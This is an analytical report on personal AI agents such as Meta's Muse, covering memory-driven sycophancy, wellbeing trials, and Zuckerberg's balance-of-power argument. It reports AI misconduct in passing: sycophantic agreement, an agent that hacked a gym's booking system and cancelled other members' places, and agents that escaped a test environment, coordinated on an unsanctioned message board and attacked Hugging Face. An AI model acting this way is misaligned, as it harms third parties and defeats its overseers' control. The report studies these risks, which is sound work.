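The hook kept people for only about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did, and the experiment didn't test whether it would keep working with repeated use. Personal agents also differ from companions, since few people feel guilty about leaving an app that orders their groceries. But the hook relies on curiosity, which doesn't require a relationship, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. An agent that finishes an errand and then mentions that it has found something else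 the user might like is using much the same method. Users will sometimes be glad to hear it, but a developer can't tell when from the number of replies.

### Does an assistant that knows its user flatter more?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since found a broad effect in most of the models they tested.

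For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers turned each student's conversations into a memory profile, like the notes a personal agent keeps. They then asked five models, with and without a profile, about ten conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the person to be wrong.

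Without a profile, 30 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did not suggest any fault. Adding a profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Giving Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini the students' full conversations had a much smaller effect than giving them the profiles. The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profiles, mattered more than the facts about the student.

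Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to get the model to agree with a doubtful claim. Each message was written for an invented person. Placing a short profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated science conversation came between the profile and the message.

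Agents like Muse, which add notes about the user to a request, tend to use the more sensitive arrangement. The researchers suggest leaving the profile out, or summarising it differently, when the user needs a correction. That is easy when the user asks about history, but harder when an agent is checking whether a holiday fits the user's budget, because it needs to know the budget.

Memory also creates a new way for assistants to be sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the assistant, to see whether it will go along with the false premise. If someone insists they asked the agent last week to cancel a subscription, the agent should check its notes before agreeing.

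The rate of inappropriate agreement varied far more between models than it did when a profile was added to any one of them. Without a profile, it ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with the Claude models close to zero. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The researchers worked at Meta but didn't test its Muse Spark model. The test messages were artificial, so the rates don't measure how often people encounter sycophancy in daily use.

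A score near zero is encouraging but doesn't prove the model has good judgment. None of the test messages made a claim that was plainly correct, so a model that disagreed with everybody would do very well. A low average can also hide bad behaviour towards a few people, as the simulated therapy chats showed.

### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

Some users missed GPT-4o badly. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and more protests followed under the slogan "Keep4o".

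The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is still several hundred thousand people. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers and most people use ChatGPT for free.

The protests over losing GPT-4o show that some users were attached to it, but they don't prove that flattery is addictive. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described the model as "like a friend of my heart" and cried all morning after losing it. One researcher warned that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to fight its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself.

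But many of the complaints were more practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found attachment to the model in 402, about 27 per cent. Other people had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around it, and they were angry that OpenAI had removed it without notice or choice. OpenAI (2026) also said some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined the later protests and found that about 30 per cent of posts concerned people's own experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in the company.

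Protesters also called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint clinically and, as its title suggests, disputes it. Users may have been reacting to something else, such as less agreement or a different style, but they had still lost something they valued. Someone who is grieving or frightened can reasonably want a kind answer, and giving one doesn't require saying anything false.

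Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that warmth and sycophancy are separate. In one experiment, they gave people the same advice in either a friendly or a machine-like style. Whether the advice took people's side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the style made no significant difference to either.

Developers may find it hard to train a model to be warm without also making it sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A model rewarded for sounding kind may learn that agreeing with users is the easiest way to do it. To prevent this, developers would also have to reward answers that kindly tell users they are wrong, even when users give those answers a thumbs-down.

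## Are people better or worse off for using AI assistants?

AI assistants have helped some people learn more and, for a while, feel less lonely, but trials lasting up to a month have found little effect on the average user's emotional health. The people who use chatbots most tend to report more dependence and less contact with others. Some of them may have been struggling before they started, so this doesn't show that chatbots harmed them. Results also depend on the user. In one experiment, an AI adviser seemed to help business owners who were already doing well and to hurt those who weren't.

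### AI tutors

The AI tutor has the most evidence behind it of anything Zuckerberg promises in his August essay. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind tested a tutor built on its Gemini model with 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools. After eight weeks, students who had the tutor scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the control group, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026). A gain of that size would move a student in the middle of the group above about 60 per cent of it. The students who were already strongest gained the most.

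A longer American trial found a smaller effect. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen students used Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers set Khanmigo to coach students rather than give them answers. Assigning students to the program raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The researchers estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 standard deviations, which implies that the average student took part about half as much as intended. The students also had Khan Academy's exercises, so the result doesn't show how much the AI tutor added.

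Younger children may not use an AI tutor at all. In two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), schools set aside time for pupils to use an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of the pupils left to use it alone never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. When an adult sat with the children to keep them engaged, use rose by only one to four minutes a week.

Some trials also include human help that a free tutor for billions of people would lack. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, with 165 British secondary pupils. Seventeen expert tutors supervised the model and took responsibility for everything it sent to pupils, so the trial tested a model and a teacher working together.

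### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely straight away. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) had people rate their loneliness before and after chatting with an AI companion each day for a week. Their ratings averaged 36.6 before a chat and fell by about 7.6 points afterwards. People underestimated how much the chatbot would help. But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily questions felt like someone checking in.

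The relief may not make people less lonely over time. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to play word games or to chat with a companion chatbot every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

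Random assignment may also hide a benefit for people who want a chatbot's company. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which people first said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both. Those who would choose AI support benefited more from it. But the experience also changed the preferences of people who wouldn't have chosen it, so a company could create some of the demand that it later cites as proof that people want the product.

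### Why a capable model isn't enough

Even a model that can answer a question correctly can fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

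The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 91–99% |
| The model talks with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Most people in every group misjudged how urgently to seek care, and the error rate was about the same across groups.

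Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Across the whole study, the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and roughly a third of these were right. People's final choices were right only slightly more often, so they were not good at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

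All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also role-playing from a written scenario, whereas real patients can feel their own symptoms. A personal agent with access to someone's medical records might avoid the problem of missing information, but it would still have to get the person to act on the right suggestion and ignore the wrong ones.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues randomly gave half of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, and gave the others standard training guides. The assistant had no significant average effect on revenue and profit. But it made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

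The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, explains that weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Owners of stronger businesses tended to choose advice that fitted their circumstances. Cutting prices is risky because it reduces the profit on each sale. If a shop buys an item for 70 shillings and cuts its price from 100 to 90, its profit per item falls from 30 to 20, so it has to sell 50 per cent more to earn the same amount.

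AI doesn't always widen such gaps. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reviews studies of workers in similar jobs and finds that AI often helps the weaker ones most. Whether AI narrows or widens a gap may depend on the kind of task. A customer-service worker can often copy a good answer, but a shopkeeper has to decide which of ten plausible ideas suits the shop. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. Gains from the model depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers, not on their grades or what they already knew. People who were bad at this gained little or even did worse.

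A personal agent could do some of the filtering of advice for its user, but it could also act on generic advice before a struggling shopkeeper had time to doubt it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial of a chatbot's emotional effects, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more engaging one. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

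None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. All participants used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

The researchers randomised which version people used, but people decided for themselves how long to use it, so heavy users could be lonelier even if use doesn't cause loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others become heavy users. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users would be people who were already lonely.

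| Group | People | Lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 180 | 100 | 56% |
| Everyone else | 820 | 100 | 12% |

Heavy users are far more likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot hasn't changed anyone. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring loneliness at the start, as this trial did, but that doesn't account for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who then spends every evening with ChatGPT.

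The same distinction explains a finding that seemed to favour voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that people using voice in this trial had better emotional wellbeing after adjustment for usage time. That adjustment brings back the problem that randomisation was meant to solve. If voice leads some people to talk for longer, the groups being compared at equal usage are no longer similar.

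Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as affectionate language or requests for support, without anyone reading them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. They also surveyed 4,076 people, including some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. An average over all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people most likely to become attached.

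Heavy use could still cause harm, most obviously by taking time away from other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, through it, lower wellbeing. This is plausible, but people may also turn to a companion because they already see less of their friends.

### Chatbots that behave like friends

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomised how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its user. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. Adding the vector made Llama 3.1 warmer, more personal and more likely to describe feelings and experiences as if it had them, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.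 The researchers used five settings, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most friendly).

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional subjects or politics, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the friendly versions with the distant ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

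| Outcome | Friendly minus distant |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People enjoyed the friendly versions more at first, but the difference shrank by almost two thirds. They also became more attached to the friendly versions, with no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health, and didn't rate them as more helpful. A company that judged these versions by the first conversation would greatly overestimate how much people would enjoy them a month later.

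The estimate for emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 SD. A friendly manner therefore probably has less effect on the average person's emotional health than leaving Facebook did. But this study compares two kinds of chatbot and, like the ChatGPT trial, doesn't compare using a chatbot with not using one.

The subject of the conversations made a small difference. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a second group of 1,506 people, who talked to the chatbot only once, suggests that talking about feelings didn't do harm. People who discussed politics for a month were doing better than this group, and those who discussed their feelings were doing about the same. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people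 randomly between the two studies.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern that occurs in addiction. About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that if 100 people were given a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one, about 4 more of them would show it. When the friendly chatbot also discussed emotional subjects, the figure was about 9 in 100. The pattern is an early warning sign, not a diagnosis. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

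Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of +0.5, and people found the friendliest version off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023. Developers who follow users' ratings may therefore end up close to the level that creates the most attachment, even without aiming for it.

Memory, which personal agents depend on, had no effect on emotional or social health, though people saw a chatbot with memory as slightly more like a friend. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar result. In the study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third's had no information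 about them. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Five days of conversation is very little, though, compared with the years of messages in an inbox that Muse can read.

### What people can do without the assistant

An AI assistant can improve people's work while they have it but leave them less able to work without it. A Wharton-led study by Bastani and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 per cent worse on exams than students who had never used it. But students using a purpose-built tutor at Harvard learned more than twice as much as in a good conventional class. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, describes both experiments and attributes the difference to how schools use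 the technology. Students have less reason to practise when they can get a finished answer, and a good tutor avoids this by making them work the answer out.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* examines what happens when people lose access to AI after using it for a task. People who had relied on it heavily did the original task well even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up without AI if they had stayed engaged with the work. Participants chose how engaged to be, so more conscientious people may simply have done better on both tasks.

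Losing a skill doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill matters only if people need it to understand the world, to judge what they value or to act on those values. By that standard, few people would be worse off for forgetting how to fill in an airline's booking form.

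Comparing options is riskier to hand over to an agent. A person who stops checking hotel prices will struggle to tell when the agent has chosen badly, so approving its choices will protect them less each year. Nobody has yet measured whether personal agents have this effect.

### When people hand over their judgment

Sharma and three colleagues (two of the four are from Anthropic) looked for a more serious loss of independence, which they call disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or moves their judgments or actions away from their own values. The researchers can't see a user's values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen. A smaller model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and Claude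 Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Type of potential harm | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 | about 770 |
| Distorted values | A user trusts only Claude's moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | about 480 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 170 |

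Anthropic says in its summary that mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of conversations about software. A personal agent that gives advice on relationships as well as programming would therefore probably be involved in more of these cases than a coding assistant.

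Most of these users asked the assistant what to do, requested messages to send to a partner and usually accepted the answer, rather than resisting an attempt to control them. Some asked Claude about almost every step of their day, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

The researchers also found signs that some of the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had apparently taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. These rates probably miss many cases, because people rarely return to a conversation to report how things turned out.

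Users' ratings were a poor way to detect disempowerment. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users had apparently acted against their values, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This makes sense because people who now believe a conspiracy theory think Claude helped them discover it, whereas people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong.

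Potential disempowerment also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study's main weakness is that an AI model graded another model's conversations, or sometimes its own. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could grade many "moderate" cases as "severe" and still reach that figure. The rates are best read as rough estimates. They also come from one company's assistant, and may be higher or lower for others.

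### People in crisis, and teenagers

About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse, suicidal thoughts or several personal crises at once. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations daily. The number of people would be lower, because someone in crisis may start several. If each person started three, that would be about 100,000 people a day.

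That figure doesn't show that the assistant caused any crisis. In any large population, many people are in crisis on a given day, and some of them will ask an assistant for help. The figure would include both someone whose crisis the assistant made worse and someone it persuaded to call a doctor. To measure the assistant's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, or who used a version with better safeguards.

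Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of some young users have led to lawsuits against AI companies. In a lawsuit, a court can examine what a chatbot wrote to one person and how that person responded, which a research trial of average effects can't do. But filing a suit doesn't prove its allegations, and even a verdict against a company wouldn't show how often such harm occurs. Research trials are also badly suited to finding rare, serious harm. If an assistant seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would probably include no such case.

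Teenagers are a particular concern because many use these products and the largest trials of emotional effects exclude them. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70 per cent of American teenagers have used AI for companionship, but they recruited only adults for their trials. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personalities. This precaution isn't evidence that the characters caused harm. If Meta restored access in stages, researchers could compare teenagers who got it early with those still waiting.

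### No long trial of a personal agent

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use a personal agent that acts for them and followed them for months. A three-month trial that began the day Muse launched would still be running in early December. OpenClaw has been available for about a year, but its users chose it and set it up themselves, so they are very different from the general public.

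None of the closest experiments tested a general assistant that could act for its user over several months. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had their assistant for about two and a half months, but it only gave advice. Students in Tennessee used Khanmigo for up to two years, but only for mathematics. The trials of chatbots with memory lasted at most four weeks, and the chatbots couldn't send emails or spend money.

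Because agents can act for their users, their effects on wellbeing could be better or worse than those found in chatbot trials. Someone whose agent saves them three hours of paperwork a week might spend that time with friends, a benefit those trials could not have found. But they might also stop ringing a cousin whose birthday the agent now tracks, and the agent might spend more of their money than they realise.

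A useful trial could offer a free subscription to a randomly chosen half of its volunteers. After six months, researchers could compare the two groups' mood, spending and time with other people, and ask everyone to plan a trip without an agent. The groups would have to be large, because many people wouldn't use the offer. If only half did, an effect of 0.06 SD, the same size as that of leaving Facebook, would shrink to an average difference of 0.03 SD. Detecting the smaller difference takes four times as many people, or about 17,500 in each group, which is still a tiny share of Muse's users.

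## Would an agent for everyone spread power or concentrate it?

Giving everyone a personal agent would probably spread useful abilities, such as drafting a legal letter, but leave control of the agents with the few companies that run them. Mark Zuckerberg expects personal agents to spread power, and his theory of AI safety depends on that. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss.

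### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg argues in Meta's August essay that a single superintelligence could never be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. More research wouldn't help, because the conflict is between people. He therefore wants as many people and businesses as possible to have their own agents, which would pursue different goals and keep one another in check, as rivals do in an economy or a democracy. By this reasoning, the most dangerous thing a leading lab could do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

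Brandtzaeg (2026) opposes Zuckerberg's plan in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, but agrees that a single, centralised superintelligence would make authoritarian control far easier. It doesn't follow that billions of agents would be safe. Democracies rely on competition between rivals, but also on rules, such as those that stop a party that wins an election from jailing the losers. Without such rules, equally powerful rivals may fight. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, compares the plan to giving everyone a dragon in the name of safety. Newton's main complaint is that Zuckerberg worries about who holds AI but not enough about whether anyone can control it.

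### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg supports his argument with three thought experiments. Each compares a world where one person or company has a superintelligent tool with a world where everyone has it.

If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong. Zuckerberg writes that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today. That is plausible for a tenant who now faces a landlord's solicitor alone. When both sides already have lawyers, better ones may only make the dispute more expensive. Suppose two firms have an equal chance of winning $10,000, and each can raise its chance by 20 percentage points by spending $1,000 on extra motions. The extra chance is worth $2,000, so both firms file. Their chances stay equal, and each ends up $1,000 worse off.

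AI would make legal motions easier to write, but judges would still have to rule on them. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly predicts "automated attrition", with machines producing endless motions and demands for documents. Courts could prevent this by limiting what each side may file, but then the protection would come from a rule that applies to everyone rather than from agents balancing each other.

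The cybersecurity example is harder to judge. Zuckerberg writes that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had the tool, it would help secure them all. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must find every one. If a company's software has 1,000 flaws and AI gives it a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing each, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, it falls to about 10 per cent. Very good tools could eventually favour defenders, as Zuckerberg predicts, but attackers may do well until then, especially against a clinic or household that rarely updates its software.

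An attack in July 2026 offers some support for each side. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face patched its vulnerabilities with widely available open models. But the attack also showed that a leading lab couldn't contain its own agents.

In practice, Zuckerberg would give defenders more than equal access. He writes that they "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", and he plans to give the government a head start by showing it new models early. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given some defenders early access to models that are good at hacking. In biology, a head start may not be enough, because people can't update their bodies like software. Zuckerberg would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Newton and Daly both object to waiting, because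 the first case could be a catastrophe.

The business example is the most convincing. If only one company had superintelligence, it could outcompete everyone. Wide access would let new firms do work that now takes a large staff, and customers usually gain from competition. But equal access doesn't guarantee equal results. In the Kenyan trial, the same assistant seemed to help strong businesses and hurt weak ones. Firms also compete for things that AI can't multiply, such as customers' attention. If every café in a town became equally good at advertising, each might bid more for the same ad space, and much of the gain would go to the company that sells it, which is often Meta.

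Agents can also harm people who wouldn't normally be considered their users' rivals. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled other people's reservations. The other members needed a secure booking system and someone to hold responsible, since giving them similar agents wouldn't have created more places. In Tech Policy Press, Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president of civil rights, raises the possibility that some users will want help with harassment or oppression, which an agent that shares its user's goals would provide.

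### Who has power over the agents?

Even if agents balanced power among their users, the users would still depend on the company that ran the agents. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, made this point on the day the essay came out, calling the arrangement "home ownership in a company town". According to Shimabukuro (2026), he argued that if every agent runs on Meta's infrastructure and under its licences, people get access to power without holding it themselves.

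Muse fits that description well, because Meta can change its behaviour or price for every user at once. A user can complain or leave, but has no comparable power over Meta. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, in the Lowy Institute's *No Mark Zuckerberg the future is not yet for everyone*, argue that this arrangement can strengthen individuals and the company at the same time. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries as a way to give everyone tools and information. In their view, Facebook gained the most.

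Zuckerberg's theory also requires agents to catch one another's mistakes, and copies of one model are badly suited to this. Two people about to sign a lease together might each ask an agent to check it. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of missing a harmful clause and they fail independently, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies that always miss the same clauses, both will miss it 10 per cent of the time. Users can give their agents different goals, but the agents will still share blind spots.

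Copies may also cooperate when they should be checking one another. The evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents were all in an evaluation for one company. Personal agents would have users with opposing interests, which might make them less likely to cooperate.

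Zuckerberg accepts part of this point, writing that the balance would be better if several labs had models with different values. But he also defends distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Distillation spreads capability by helping smaller labs catch up, but it may also pass on the original model's faults.

Some of Meta's power doesn't depend on who owns an agent. Newton reports that the company has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. Austin asks how this fits with Zuckerberg's call for a balance of power. A personal agent can help someone write to a senator, but it doesn't give them the money to match Meta's political spending.

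### The compute auction

Zuckerberg hasn't specified what kind of auction Meta would use to sell extra computing power. In one common kind, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose Ana and Ben have each received an eviction notice, from different landlords. Both want an hour of the most capable model tonight to prepare a defence, but Meta has only one hour to sell. They need it equally, in the sense that each would give up 1 per cent of their savings for it.

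| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Bid | $20 | $2,000 |
| Result | No extra computing | Wins the hour and pays $20 |

Ben pays 0.01 per cent of his savings, while Ana would lose even if she were desperate enough to bid half of hers. The auction gives the hour to the person willing to pay the most, at the lowest price that beats the other bid, but it doesn't measure who needs the hour more. Brandtzaeg also objects that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power.

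Auctions encourage people to leave trivial jobs until the middle of the night, when computing is cheap, and the income could pay for more servers and the free version. If Meta had two hours of computing to sell, Ana and Ben would each get one for very little. But as Daly points out, an auction matters only while computing is scarce, and then the wealthy get more of it.

The free version guarantees Ana a minimum that is enough for many purposes, and Ben having better recipes doesn't make hers worse. In a lawsuit or a negotiation, however, the outcome depends on how her agent compares with the other side's. If her landlord, rather than Ben, bought the hour, she could lose her flat. Meta could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same number of bidding credits each month, though it would then earn less from its richest users.

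So far the auction is only a plan, and Muse sells subscriptions at fixed prices. Fewer than 3 per cent of American households have a paid AI subscription, according to Frazier's *Manifesto Destiny* (2026). Even a free agent doesn't reach everyone, since a third of the world's people have no internet access, as Austin notes.

### If AI improves itself

Zuckerberg concedes that self-improving AI could upset the balance of power. Such a system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity. It could then have more effective capacity than everyone else combined with only about 1 per cent of the world's computing power. If its share of computing power is *s*, its effective capacity is 100*s*, compared with 1 − *s* for everyone else, and the two are equal when *s* = 1/101.

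Zuckerberg also believes that any lab that doesn't put substantial computing power into self-improvement will fall behind. He wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he repeated this in September. He was responding to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported.

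But people's agents could run on most of the computers and still have only a small share of the intelligence. Suppose the labs devote 80 per cent of their computing capacity to people's agents and 20 per cent to a self-improving system, which then becomes 100 times as efficient. That system would have 25 times the effective capacity of people's agents, or 96 per cent of the total. The remedy works only if people's agents quickly get the same improvements. Labs would have a commercial reason to share them, because cheaper agents are easier to sell, but they might not do it in time.

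Zuckerberg adds that labs should watch a self-improving system's goals closely and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. But he also warns that the US could lose its lead if a policy delayed American models by even a month. If a month matters that much, companies seem unlikely to stop for an ambiguous warning. He also says several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems might check one another, but he admits there is no clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent.

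Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejects the whole approach. Chan and Ortutay quote him calling Meta's path "one of human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and favours controllable AI tools instead. A pause would address the problem of control directly, but it would need to include China. Otherwise, Zuckerberg's fear of foreign labs racing ahead would be justified.

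### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI system or company seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's cooperation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can manage without that cooperation and have less reason to do what people want. The losses can reinforce one another, for example when companies that need fewer workers use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers. Nobody has to plan this, because each step can look sensible to the person taking it.

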